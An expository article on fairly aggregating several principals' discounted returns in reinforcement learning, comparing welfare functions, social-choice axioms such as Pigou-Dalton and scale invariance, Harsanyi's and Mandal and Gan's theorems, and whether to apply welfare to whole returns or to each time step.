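# Fair aggregation of several principals' discounted returns in reinforcement learning

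## One agent, several principals: returns, patience and welfare functions

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring a high total of numerical rewards over time. In the standard theory, the agent receives a single stream of rewards. In practice, one agent often acts for several parties, called principals, and what is good for one may be bad for another. Other terms for principals in the literature are "users", "beneficiaries" and "objectives". Fair aggregation is the problem of combining the principals' separate rewards into one quantity for the agent to maximise, without sacrificing some principals to the rest.

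Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, begin with an imagined logistics company whose agent maximises the number of completed deliveries. Deliveries increase, but some days later customers in certain places complain that their service has become worse, and it stays bad, perhaps because clusters of closely packed addresses yield more deliveries than scattered ones. When the engineers raise the reward for deliveries to the neglected places, other places go without. This happens because the objective counts deliveries without recording who received them. Weng (2019), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a traffic-light controller at a junction with eight lanes. The usual objective there is the average waiting time over all lanes, so the controller can leave one lane waiting very long if that keeps the average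 low.

### The decision process

Both cases fit a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions. At each time step t = 0, 1, 2, …, the agent observes a state s (where the van is, which parcels are waiting) and picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. In the ordinary model, a single reward function assigns a number to each state-action pair. With n principals there are n such functions, so each step produces a list of n rewards, and principal i receives rᵢ(s, a). For the delivery agent, rᵢ could be 1 when a parcel reaches district i and 0 otherwise.

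Each principal also needs a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. Most work on fair reinforcement learning uses one factor for everybody. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, instead give each principal i its own factor γᵢ. The model in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) also has a separate factor for each objective. This section allows separate factors and treats a common factor as a special case.

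A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy uses only the current state. Whenever the van is at the depot with the same parcels waiting, the policy prescribes the same action, or the same probabilities over actions. A history-dependent policy can also use anything that happened earlier in the run. Bahmani and colleagues define an intermediate class, counting policies, which use only the current state and the number of steps taken.

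A fair policy may need to take into account what each principal has already received. Fan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that buys groceries for a household whose members disagree about dessert. Whose favourite it bought last week is relevant to what it should buy today, but the assistant can't tell if the state records only that the fridge is empty. The designer can fix this by adding to the state a running total of what each principal has received. A policy that uses this total depends on history in the original model but is stationary in the enlarged one.

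### Discounting and patience

Write rᵢ(t) for the reward that principal i receives at step t. The return of principal i is the discounted sum over a whole run:

Gᵢ = rᵢ(0) + γᵢ rᵢ(1) + γᵢ² rᵢ(2) + …

Gᵢ is random because chance affects the run. Its expectation E[Gᵢ] is its average over all the runs a given policy can produce, weighted by their probabilities.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes two roles for the discount factor. It keeps the return finite when a run never ends, provided the rewards are bounded, and it gives more weight to early rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The overview also interprets discounting by γ as assuming a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step.

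That reading does not easily explain unequal discount factors. If the interaction ends for everybody at the same moment, everybody should have the same γ. The factors could differ if principals can leave separately, as a customer does by cancelling a contract, but differing preferences are a more natural explanation. Bahmani and colleagues trace the differences to incentives, institutional roles and strategic priorities. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, imagines a household robot that serves Alice and her husband Bob, and sees no reason to assume that the two discount the future alike. A principal with a high discount factor is patient, meaning that later rewards keep more of their weight.

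A common measure of patience is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a paper on engine control, uses it as a rule of thumb for how many future steps an agent considers. A discount factor γ of 0.5 gives a horizon of 2 steps, and 0.9 gives 10.

Rewards beyond the horizon still carry weight. A principal with factor 0.5 places 75% of its total weight on the first two steps, and a principal with factor 0.9 places about 65% on the first ten (only 19% on the first two). *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses a stricter definition of the horizon, the smallest number of steps after which the remaining share of the weight is within a fixed tolerance. At a tolerance of 5%, this is 5 steps for the factor 0.5 and 29 steps for 0.9. By either definition, the second principal looks roughly five or six times as far ahead.

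Patience also inflates the return itself. A constant reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 for the impatient principal and 10 for the patient one, although both receive exactly the same thing. The normalised return removes this effect:

normalised return of principal i = (1 − γᵢ) Gᵢ

A constant reward of 1 now yields a return of 1 at any level of patience. Kim and Lee define returns this way to keep them on the same scale as the rewards. *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (2026) derives the same formula from the probabilistic interpretation of discounting, in which 1/(1 − γ) is the expected number of rounds. Dividing the accumulated payoff by this number gives an average payoff per round.

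In Pitis's main example, normalising the returns reverses their order. Play has a discount factor of 0.5 and a reward of 0.5 per step, while work has a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 0.3 per step. The return is 1 for playing forever and 3 for working forever, but after normalisation the figures are 0.5 and 0.3.

The choice to normalise returns affects how the principals' gains compare. Without normalisation, a reward of 1 at step 0 adds 1 to either principal's return, and the same reward at any later step adds more to the patient principal's return. With normalisation, a reward of 1 at step 0 adds 0.5 for the principal with discount factor 0.5 and only 0.1 for the patient principal, whose factor is 0.9. The patient principal gains more only from step 3 onwards (at step 3, 0.073 against 0.063).

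### Welfare functions

A welfare function W turns a list of numbers v = (v₁, …, vₙ), one per principal, into a single number for the agent to maximise. Fan and colleagues show why the choice of W matters by comparing a policy that gives the first principal 10 and the second 0 with one that gives both 4. The table gives each outcome's score under formulas from *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Cousins, Asadi and colleagues, 2024). In the Gini formula, v₍₁₎ is the smallest entry of v, v₍₂₎ is the next smallest, and so on. The weights sum to 1 and never increase from the worst-off principal to the best-off.

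| Welfare function | Formula | (10, 0) | (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | (v₁ + … + vₙ) / n | 5 | 4 |
| Nash | (v₁ · v₂ · … · vₙ)^(1/n) | 0 | 4 |
| Max-min | smallest of v₁, …, vₙ | 0 | 4 |
| Generalised Gini, weights 5/9 and 4/9 | w₁v₍₁₎ + … + wₙv₍ₙ₎ | 4.44 | 4 |
| Generalised Gini, weights 2/3 and 1/3 | same | 3.33 | 4 |
| Power mean, p = 1/2 | ((v₁ᵖ + … + vₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p) | 2.5 | 4 |

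Utilitarian welfare is the average of the principals' returns (some papers use the sum, which ranks outcomes identically), and it ranks the lopsided outcome higher. Max-min welfare, also known as egalitarian welfare, depends only on the worst-off principal's return. Nash welfare is the geometric mean, which is zero if any principal's return is zero, so (10, 0), (1000, 0) and (0, 0) all score zero.

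The two Gini rows rank (10, 0) and (4, 4) differently because their weights differ. Both sets of weights come from *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020). The first appears in a small theoretical example. The second follows the paper's experiments, where each weight is half the one before, which gives 2/3 and 1/3 for two principals. Moving from (10, 0) to (4, 4) lowers the total from 10 to 8, so (4, 4) ranks higher only when the weight on the worst-off principal exceeds 0.6. "Generalised Gini welfare" names a family of functions, so a claim about what it favours needs to specify the weights. Siddique and colleagues note that the family approaches utilitarian welfare as the weights become equal, and max-min welfare as all the weight moves to the worst-off.

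The power mean links the three remaining functions through one parameter, p ≤ 1. At p = 1 it is utilitarian welfare. As p falls, low entries count for more; the limit at p = 0 is Nash welfare, and the limit as p goes to minus infinity is max-min welfare. The score of (10, 0) drops below 4, the score of (4, 4), once p is less than about 0.76, so a designer who wants (4, 4) to score higher does not have to lower p all the way to 0. Deciding which of these functions is fair requires axioms, not just scores.

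Nash welfare and the power mean require non-negative entries, so Cousins and colleagues assume non-negative rewards. Utilitarian, max-min and Gini welfare also accept negative entries, such as negated waiting times.

Scale also affects the functions differently. If one principal's returns all double, the Nash welfare of every policy rises by the same factor, so the best policy stays the best. Normalising the returns therefore never changes the choice under Nash welfare, but it can under the others. In Pitis's example, playing forever gives the work objective nothing, and working forever gives the play objective nothing. The sum of returns is higher for working before normalisation (3 to 1) and higher for playing after it (0.5 to 0.3).

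### Three objectives in one notation

The inputs to W could be expected returns, the returns of one run, or the rewards of one step. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, set out all three for a model with one common discount factor. With a separate factor γᵢ inside each return Gᵢ, the three options are as follows.

| Objective | What the agent maximises | Name in the literature |
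|---|---|---|
| Welfare of expected returns | W(E[G₁], …, E[Gₙ]) | scalarised expected returns (SER) |
| Expected welfare | E[W(G₁, …, Gₙ)] | expected scalarised returns (ESR) |
| Step-by-step welfare | E[Σₜ δᵗ W(r₁(t), …, rₙ(t))] | returns of scalarised rewards (RSR) |

The three formulas differ in when they apply W. Welfare of expected returns averages each principal's return over the possible runs, then applies W to those averages. Expected welfare applies W to the returns of each run, then averages the results over the runs. Step-by-step welfare applies W to the rewards at each step, then adds up the results over time.

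Mertens and colleagues illustrate the difference with a company that assigns three employees to toxic tasks, one task each per day, on a monthly schedule. Harm is not proportional to dose, so it matters when one applies the harm curve. Applying it to each day's dose measures acute poisoning, which corresponds to step-by-step welfare. Applying it to the monthly total measures the harm from a month's accumulated dose, which corresponds to expected welfare. Chronic harm depends on average exposure over many months, so measuring it means applying the curve to that average, as in welfare of expected returns. All three kinds of harm are real, and Mertens and colleagues object that existing methods make the employer pick one.

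Research on fairness has mostly worked with whole returns. Weng, Siddique and colleagues, and Cousins and colleagues all define their goal as the welfare of expected returns. So does *FairDICE* (2025), which learns from previously collected data. Fan and colleagues use expected welfare instead. *AETDICE* (2026) treats these two as the central paradigms for non-linear objectives and attributes the split to the fact that, when W is non-linear, applying it before averaging gives a different result from applying it after.

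The same fact limits the common shortcut, used in *FairDICE*, of writing Nash welfare as a sum of logarithms. The geometric mean and the sum of logarithms rank outcomes identically when each principal's return is a fixed positive number, but their averages can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy gives two principals (1, 1) or (9, 9) with equal probability, and another always gives (4, 4). Expected Nash welfare is 5 for the first policy and 4 for the second, but the expected sum of logarithms is about 2.2 for the first and 2.8 for the second, so the ranking reverses. The shortcut preserves the ranking of policies by welfare of expected returns, but it changes the objective for expected welfare, which averages over runs, and for step-by-step welfare, which sums over steps.

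The third row of the table introduces a new discount factor, δ. In the first two rows, each principal's own factor γᵢ is applied inside Gᵢ, before W combines the returns. Step-by-step welfare first merges the rewards at each step into one number that belongs to no particular principal, so someone has to choose δ when the principals' factors differ. Discounting each reward by its owner's factor before applying W does not really avoid this choice. For Nash welfare, it is equivalent to setting δ to the geometric mean of the principals' factors, which is about 0.67 for the pair 0.5 and 0.9.

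Mertens and colleagues note that all three objectives select the same policy when W is linear, as in utilitarian welfare. This result depends on their assumption that all principals share a discount factor. If the factors differ, welfare of expected returns and expected welfare are still equal under utilitarian welfare, but step-by-step welfare discounts every principal's rewards by the same δ and can select a different policy.

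Two questions are still open. The first is whether the welfare function should apply to whole returns, either expected or run by run, or to the rewards at each time step. The second is which principal each choice favours when one is more patient than another. A designer who serves one principal with a discount factor of 0.5 and another with 0.9 must answer both together, because moving the welfare function from returns to time steps also changes whose patience counts.

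## Axioms for choosing a welfare function

Welfare functions can rank (10, 0) and (4, 4) differently, and their scores don't show which function a designer should use. Social choice theory, the branch of economics that studies collective decisions, uses axioms to compare such functions. An axiom is a general condition on rankings that a designer can accept or reject on its merits, before seeing which policy it favours. Below, u and v are lists of non-negative numbers with one entry per principal, and W(v) > W(u) means that the welfare function W ranks v above u.

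### Five axioms, four welfare functions

Monotonicity, the mildest condition, requires that W(v) ≥ W(u) whenever vᵢ ≥ uᵢ for every principal i, so raising one principal's entry never lowers welfare. All four functions satisfy it.

Pareto optimality also requires welfare to increase whenever at least one principal gains and none loses: if vᵢ ≥ uᵢ for every i and vⱼ > uⱼ for some j, then W(v) > W(u). Max-min welfare violates this because it scores (1, 1) and (1, 2) equally. Nash welfare satisfies it when all entries are positive, but scores (10, 0) and (1000, 0) equally. If the delivery van can't reach one district, every policy has a Nash welfare of zero, so the agent has no incentive to serve the other districts well.

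Symmetry, or anonymity, means that swapping two principals' entries leaves W unchanged. All four functions are symmetric. Siddique and colleagues treat symmetry as an assumption that all the objectives are equally important. A designer who wants to favour a particular group, such as patients at high risk, must either drop symmetry or build the group's greater need into its rewards.

The Pigou-Dalton transfer principle, the axiom most directly about equality, requires welfare to rise when an amount ε moves from principal i to principal j, where vᵢ > vⱼ and 0 < ε < vᵢ − vⱼ. Moving 4 units turns (10, 0) into (6, 4), which raises Nash welfare from 0 to 4.90, max-min welfare from 0 to 4, and Gini welfare with weights 2/3 and 1/3 from 3.33 to 4.67. Utilitarian welfare stays at 5 and satisfies only the weaker version that Cousins and colleagues use, in which such a transfer never lowers welfare.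 With three principals, max-min welfare can also stay the same, since (1, 5, 9) and (1, 7, 7) both score 1.

Scale invariance concerns units. Multiply each principal's entries by a positive constant of its own, the same constant in both lists. The ranking of the two lists must not change. All four functions pass the easier test in which every principal has the same constant, but only Nash welfare passes with separate constants, because both products then grow by the same factor. Each of the other three reverses a ranking:

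- Utilitarian welfare scores (9, 1) at 5 and (4, 4) at 4. Doubling the second principal's entries gives (9, 2) and (4, 8), which score 5.5 and 6.
- Max-min welfare scores (4, 4) at 4 and (6, 3) at 3. Multiplying the second principal's entries by 4 gives (4, 16) and (6, 12), which score 4 and 6.
- Gini welfare with weights 2/3 and 1/3 scores (1, 3) at 1.67 and (2, 2) at 2. Multiplying the second principal's entries by 10 gives (1, 30) and (2, 20), which score 10.67 and 8.

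The Gini row of the table assumes positive weights that strictly decrease from the worst-off principal to the best-off, as Siddique and colleagues do.

| | Monotonicity | Pareto optimality | Symmetry | Pigou-Dalton | Scale invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | yes | yes | yes | weak version only | no |
| Nash | yes | if all entries are positive | yes | if all entries are positive | yes |
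| Max-min | yes | no | yes | weak version only, from three principals up | no |
| Generalised Gini | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

### What singles out the Gini family

Siddique and colleagues define fairness by three of these conditions (Pareto optimality, symmetry and the transfer principle) and choose Gini welfare because it satisfies all three. Nash welfare also satisfies them when entries are positive, so singling out the Gini family takes a further axiom. Weymark (1981), in *Generalized gini inequality indices*, supplied one for rankings of income distributions.

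Under Weymark's axiom, if the lists u, v and z all put the principals in the same order from worst-off to best-off, then adding z to both u and v must not change which of the two ranks higher. The only functions that satisfy this axiom together with continuity, monotonicity, symmetry and the transfer principle are the generalised Gini functions. The axiom makes W behave like a weighted sum among lists that share an order. By symmetry, the same weights apply to every other order, and by the transfer principle, the worst-off principal gets the largest weight.

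Nash welfare violates Weymark's axiom. It is 3 for (1, 9) and 2.83 for (2, 4). Adding (0, 10) to both lists reverses the ranking, because Nash welfare is then 4.36 for (1, 19) and 5.29 for (2, 14). If the extra 10 comes from a source outside the agent's control, an agent that maximises Nash welfare needs to know about it, whereas one that maximises Gini welfare can ignore such income as long as it doesn't change the order of the principals.

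With three or more principals, Gini welfare can change its ranking of two options based on the return of a principal whom the choice doesn't affect. Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the options are (5, 25, x) and (10, 16, x). At x = 0 the scores are 5.83 and 6, so the second option wins. At x = 50 they are 19.17 and 18.67, so the first wins. This never happens with the sum, or with the product when all returns are positive. Cousins and colleagues credit Debreu and Gorman with the axioms behind the power means, a family that includes both the sum and the product. Those axioms replace Weymark's condition with the principle that unaffected parties should not matter.

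### Mandal and Gan's theorem

Weymark's axioms are about incomes. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, state axioms for sequential decisions directly, adapting a framework that Kaneko and Nakamura published in 1979. An agent acts for H steps, and Vᵢ(π) is principal i's expected total reward under policy π, without discounting. A welfare function assigns a number to each policy, given the principals' reward functions, and must satisfy four conditions:

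1. Pareto optimality. If π gives every principal at least as much as π′ and gives somebody more, then π ranks higher.
2. Independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality. Compare π₁ with π₂, and then compare another pair of policies, possibly under other reward functions. If the ratio Vᵢ(π₁)/Vᵢ(π₂) is the same in both comparisons for every principal, both must come out the same way.
3. Anonymity. Permuting the reward functions among the principals changes nothing.
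4. Continuity. If π₂ ranks between π₁ and π₃, some mixture of π₁ and π₃ is exactly as good as π₂. For expected returns, mixing in their sense has the same effect as tossing a biased coin at the start to decide which policy to follow.

They prove that any welfare function satisfying all four axioms ranks policies exactly as Nash welfare does if at least four actions are available in each state. Max-min welfare violates the first two axioms, and Gini welfare with positive, strictly decreasing weights violates only the second.

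Mandal and Gan show that max-min welfare breaks the second axiom by using the pair (4, 4) and (6, 3) from the scale test above, up to a common factor. The ranking of this pair also reverses under every Gini weighting with two positive, unequal weights, except 2/3 and 1/3, where the two lists tie both before and after the rescaling. For those weights they give a second example, but it contains a slip, because the ranking does not reverse. The two policies score 0.53 and 0.61 per step before the rescaling and 0.72 and 0.86 after it. The conclusion still holds, because the ranking of (1, 3) and (2, 2) does reverse under these weights.

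The proof converts the welfare function into a ranking of lists of positive numbers. To compare lists x and y, it sets rewards so that one action always gives each principal i the amount xᵢ and another always gives yᵢ, then ranks the lists by which action the agent should repeat under the welfare function. By the second axiom, the result depends only on the ratios xᵢ/yᵢ. By continuity, each list x is as good as some list in which everybody gets the same amount, F(x). The second axiom also implies that the ranking by F does not change when each principal's amounts are rescaled separately. A 1976 theorem by Osborne shows that such a ranking must order lists by a product of powers of their entries, and anonymity makes the powers equal.

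For two principals, a shorter argument derives the ranking by Nash welfare without using continuity. By anonymity, (2, 1) and (1, 2) are equally good. Doubling the first principal's entries must preserve the tie, so (4, 1) and (2, 2) are also equally good. In general, (√a, √b) and (√b, √a) are tied, and multiplying the first principal's entries by √a and the second's by √b shows that (a, b) is exactly as good as a list that gives both principals √(ab). Pareto optimality ranks these equal lists by size, which is the ranking by Nash welfare. The same argument works for more principals if one shifts the entries around in a circle instead of swapping two of them.

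Both arguments cover only positive returns. Mandal and Gan allow rewards of zero, but when a principal's return is zero, Nash welfare itself violates their first axiom, and the ratios in the second may be undefined. The theorem is therefore safest to apply when every principal has a positive return under every policy worth considering.

### Which axiom would a defender of Gini or max-min reject?

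The second axiom, labeled "independence of irrelevant alternatives", combines two requirements. The first is that the ranking of two policies should depend only on the returns those two policies give the principals, whatever other policies exist. Max-min and Gini welfare both meet this requirement, since they compute a policy's score from its own returns. Both fail the second requirement, scale invariance, so the axiom's label makes their failure sound worse than it is.

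There is little reason to accept scale invariance, the second axiom, when all the returns are measured in the same unit. At the traffic junction, for example, every lane's waiting time is in seconds. A defender of max-min welfare wants to know which lane waits longest, and multiplying one lane's time by 4 can change the answer.

Principals' returns may not be comparable when their rewards come from separate sources. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, consider reward functions that a designer infers from people's behaviour. Doubling all of a person's rewards, or adding a constant to them, leaves that person's best policy unchanged, so the designer can't infer the right scale from behaviour. It is then unclear who is worst off, and max-min and Gini welfare depend on an arbitrary choice of units.

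It is less clear that such cases support Nash welfare. The short proof starts by assuming that (2, 1) and (1, 2) are equally good, which is hard to justify if the numbers 2 and 1 have no common unit. Anonymity compares numbers across principals, while scale invariance treats their units as arbitrary. The two axioms make sense together if we compare proportional gains, so that doubling one principal's return is worth as much as doubling another's. Under Nash welfare, moving from (1, 100) to (2, 100) is exactly as good as moving to (1, 200). Defenders of max-min welfare will find that unacceptable, but defenders of Gini welfare with weights 2/3 and 1/3 have less reason to object, because that function scores (2, 100) at 34.67 and (1, 200) at 67.33, and so favours the rich principal even more.

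Nash welfare also needs a meaningful zero, as the example with the extra income of 10 showed. Alamdari and colleagues want a method that does not depend on either the scale or the zero point of the returns, so they replace welfare functions with voting rules such as the Borda count. Each principal ranks a policy by the share of all possible policies that the principal likes less, and the voting rule combines these ranks. A principal with a mild preference can therefore count for as much as one who has much more to gain or lose.

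Max-min welfare also fails Pareto optimality, but this is easy to repair. One option is to give the better-off principals a very small positive weight, which makes the function a member of the Gini family. Another is to use leximin, which breaks ties between the worst-off principals by comparing the next-worst-off. Leximin satisfies Pareto optimality but loses continuity. It ranks (1, 5) above (1, 1), but it ranks (1 + ε, 1 + ε) above (1, 5) for every ε > 0.

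Maximizing Nash welfare instead of the worst-off principal's return can lower that return, but only by a bounded factor. Mandal and Gan prove that if some policy gives every principal a positive return, the best Nash policy gives each of n principals at least 1/n of what it would get under the best max-min policy. Their derivation also shows that each principal gets at least 1/n of what it would get under any policy, including the one that serves that principal alone. With two principals, each therefore gets at least half of its maximum possible return.

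A loss of half can still be large. In one instance of the construction that shows the bound is tight, action a gives the two principals rewards of (0.01, 1) and action b gives (0.1, 0.1). Max-min welfare always selects b. Nash welfare mixes the two actions evenly, for an average of (0.055, 0.55) per step. Compared with max-min welfare, the first principal loses 45% and the second gains 450%. This trade looks good under scale invariance, and a defender of max-min welfare can cite it as the reason to reject the axiom.

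### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

Utilitarian welfare lacks both a strict preference for equality and scale invariance, but a different set of axioms supports it. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, earlier utilitarians such as Mill and Sidgwick assumed that we should add up utilities, and the economist John Harsanyi was the first to argue for it convincingly. Harsanyi opens his paper by conceding that the simple idea of welfare as a sum had not survived economists' criticism, and that Bergson had recommended letting welfare be any function that suits one's ethical judgements.

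Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, starts from choices under risk. A lottery is a set of outcomes with probabilities attached. The theorem has three premises:

- Each individual's preferences over lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility, so a utility function exists whose average the individual maximises.
- Society's preferences over lotteries obey the same axioms.
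- If every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent too. This is Pareto indifference.

It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant. By Pareto indifference, society's utility for a lottery can depend only on the individuals' expected utilities. If a fair coin toss decides between two lotteries, each individual's expected utility is the midpoint of its values for the two lotteries. Society also maximises expected utility, so its utility is the midpoint of its own two values. Other mixing probabilities give weighted averages instead of midpoints, and a function that preserves all weighted averages is linear up to a constant.

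The premises do not determine the weights. Ruling out negative weights requires a stronger Pareto condition, and making the weights equal requires both impartiality and a common scale for the utilities. Changing from equal weights to 0.3 and 0.7 reverses the ranking of (10, 0) and (4, 4), which then score 3 and 4.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a lottery over runs. If a principal's utility for a run is the principal's return from that run, then its expected utility is its expected return, and Harsanyi's theorem applies to any rule for ranking policies. Nash welfare is not a weighted sum, so it must violate one of the theorem's premises. Which premise it violates depends on whether the agent averages over runs before or after applying Nash welfare.

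Ranking policies by the welfare of their expected returns can violate the expected-utility axioms at the level of society. Suppose policy A always yields (1, 0) and policy B always yields (0, 1). Both have a Nash welfare of 0, but tossing a coin between them gives expected returns of (0.5, 0.5) and a Nash welfare of 0.5. Under the expected-utility axioms, a mixture of two equally good options can't be better than either of them.

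Expected welfare satisfies those axioms but conflicts with the Pareto condition. Suppose one policy yields (12, 0) or (0, 12) with equal probability, and another always yields (5, 5). Each principal expects 6 from the first policy and 5 from the second, so both prefer the first. But expected Nash welfare is 0 for the first policy and 5 for the second, so an agent that maximizes it chooses the second. A designer can defend this choice because the first policy always leaves one principal with nothing, but an agent meant to act for these principals needs a strong reason to reject what they all want. Harsanyi's theorem implies that every non-linear welfare function leads to some conflict of this kind, and Pitis extends the argument to principals with different discount factors.

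Cousins and colleagues give another argument for the sum, using a thought experiment in which someone designs a society and must then live as one of its members. The designer should maximise the average, and therefore the sum, if places are assigned at random with equal probabilities, but should maximise the minimum if an adversary assigns them. The choice between utilitarian and max-min welfare then depends on how cautious the designer should be.

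### Diamond's objection

Peter Diamond rejected Harsanyi's second premise in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967). He compares two ways of allocating a benefit that only one of two people can have. The first gives person A utility 1 and person B utility 0 for certain. The second uses a fair coin to decide who gets 1 and who gets 0. The utilities sum to 1 in every case, so Harsanyi's welfare function with equal weights ranks the two options equally. Diamond prefers the coin because it gives B a fair chance. On his view, expected-utility axioms may suit an individual's choices, but a society also has reason to care about how it distributes chances.

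A defender of Harsanyi can reply that the coin doesn't change the result, since one person still has everything and the other nothing. Diamond's preference also raises a problem of consistency. If the coin favours A, then before anyone hands over the benefit, society again faces a choice between giving it to A for certain and tossing a coin, and Diamond's preference seems to recommend another toss. To stop after the first toss, society has to take into account that B has already had a chance. Diamond's objection identifies a premise that someone who values fair procedures can coherently reject, but it doesn't refute the theorem.

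The dispute affects whether a designer should average returns across runs before or after applying the welfare function. In the example with policies A and B, the Nash welfare of expected returns rises from 0 to 0.5 when the agent tosses a coin, so this objective rewards fair chances. Expected Nash welfare stays at 0 because every run leaves one principal with nothing. Someone persuaded by Diamond has a reason to choose the first objective, while someone who cares only about how each run turns out has a reason to choose the second.

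### What the entries of the list stand for

These axioms apply to lists of numbers and do not determine whether each number is a raw return, a normalised return or the reward of a single step. Normalisation leaves all four rankings unchanged if the principals share a discount factor. If their discount factors differ, it rescales each principal's returns separately, so only the ranking by Nash welfare is certain to stay the same.

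The theorems do not determine whether to normalise returns either. Equal weights on normalised returns are equivalent to weights of 1 − γᵢ on raw returns, and Harsanyi's premises allow both these weights and equal weights on raw returns. Mandal and Gan's argument leads to Nash welfare whether or not the designer normalises. It carries over to discounted returns because a constant reward xᵢ yields xᵢ/(1 − γᵢ), and the factor 1/(1 − γᵢ) cancels from every ratio. When discount factors differ, the anonymity axiom has to be stated for exchanges of two principals' discount factors along with their rewards.

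The choice between returns and single-step rewards affects even Nash welfare, because a product of sums is not a sum of products. *Multidimensional Generalized Gini Indices* (Gajdos and Weymark, 2005) bears on this choice indirectly. It extends the Gini axioms to people who differ in several attributes. With an added separability assumption, the evaluation must first apply a Gini function to each attribute across people and then combine the results. If one treats the reward at each time step as a separate attribute, this form resembles step-by-step welfare. The separability assumption would then mean that one can judge today's distribution of rewards without knowing yesterday's. The household that disagrees about dessert has good reason to reject that assumption.

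## Small models with equal patience: whole returns or each time step

A simpler version of the household's dessert problem shows what goes wrong when an agent judges each day in isolation. At every step, the agent gives one indivisible good to principal A or principal B. The recipient gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0. Both principals have a discount factor of 0.9, so unequal patience doesn't cause the problem. All returns below are normalised. Step-by-step welfare weights step t by 0.1 × 0.9ᵗ, as the returns do, and these weights add up to 1 over an endless run.

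### Taking turns

If the agent alternates and starts with A, A receives the good at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on. Its return is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …), or about 0.526. B receives the good one step later each time, so its return is 0.9 times A's, or about 0.474. A has a small advantage because it goes first, and repeating the order A, B, B, A almost removes it (0.503 for A and 0.497 for B).

Three of the four welfare functions, when applied to whole returns, rank alternation far above giving A everything. Nash welfare is 0.499 for alternation and 0 for giving A everything. Max-min welfare is 0.474 and 0, and Gini welfare with weights 2/3 and 1/3 is 0.491 and 0.333. Utilitarian welfare is 0.5 for both.

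The difference disappears when the agent applies the same functions at each step. The rewards at any one step are (1, 0) or (0, 1), and Nash and max-min welfare are zero for both. Alternation therefore scores zero, as do giving A everything and throwing the good away at every step.

Gini welfare does penalise waste, but it is 1/3 at every step whoever gets the good, so it can't distinguish the two schedules either. No symmetric welfare function applied at each step can, because symmetry gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same score, and step-by-step welfare only adds up these scores. The total therefore doesn't depend on whether the principal who gets the good today went without it yesterday.

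We can add a third action, which gives each principal 0.4. For example, the delivery van might serve both districts in one day but lose much of the day driving between them. Step-by-step Nash welfare is 0.4 for this action and 0 for the other two, so the agent chooses it at every step and both principals end up with a return of 0.4. Applying the fairness criterion at each step therefore leaves both principals worse off than alternation, which would have given A 32% more and B 18% more.

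The loss can be much larger. Under step-by-step Nash or max-min welfare, the agent shares even if sharing gives each principal only 0.01, because giving the indivisible good to one principal leaves the other with nothing and so scores zero. Gini welfare gives that option some credit. With weights 2/3 and 1/3, the agent shares whenever sharing gives each principal more than 1/3. With the more equal weights 5/9 and 4/9, the threshold rises to 0.444, so the agent declines the 0.4 but would accept 0.45, which is still worse for both principals than taking turns.

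### Why step-by-step welfare never exceeds welfare of the whole return

In the turn-taking model, the step-by-step score of a schedule is never above the score of its whole returns. This holds for any policy if the welfare function is concave, meaning that the welfare of an average is at least the average of the welfares:

W(λu + (1 − λ)v) ≥ λW(u) + (1 − λ)W(v)

for all lists u and v and every λ between 0 and 1.

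All four functions are concave. Utilitarian welfare satisfies the condition with equality. Max-min welfare satisfies it because every principal in the mixture gets at least the same mixture of the two minimums. Gini welfare is the lowest weighted sum over all ways of assigning the weights to the principals, and a minimum of sums is concave for the same reason. Nash welfare is concave because a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean.

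Jensen's inequality extends the condition from two lists to any number of lists, with weights that add up to 1. Write wₜ = (1 − γ)γᵗ for the weight of step t and r(t) for the list of rewards at that step. The list of normalised returns is then a weighted average of the reward lists:

g = w₀r(0) + w₁r(1) + w₂r(2) + …

For non-negative rewards, the proof goes as follows.

1. Cut the run off after T steps and replace all later rewards with zeros. The zeros carry a total weight of γᵀ, so the weights still add up to 1.
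2. Apply Jensen's inequality. The welfare of the shortened returns is at least w₀W(r(0)) + w₁W(r(1)) + … up to step T − 1. The zeros add nothing, because all four functions are zero when everybody gets nothing.
3. Put the later rewards back. By monotonicity this can't lower the welfare of the returns, so W(g) is at least the sum in the second step, however large T is.

Letting T grow without limit gives

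W(g) ≥ w₀W(r(0)) + w₁W(r(1)) + w₂W(r(2)) + …

The inequality holds in every run, so it also holds on average over runs, and step-by-step welfare never exceeds expected welfare.

Under max-min and Gini welfare, the welfare of the whole returns equals the discounted sum of the welfare at each time step if the principals stay in the same order, from worst-off to best-off, at every step. Under Nash welfare, the two are equal if the principals' rewards keep the same ratio. They differ when one principal does well while another does badly and the two later swap places, with alternation as the extreme case.

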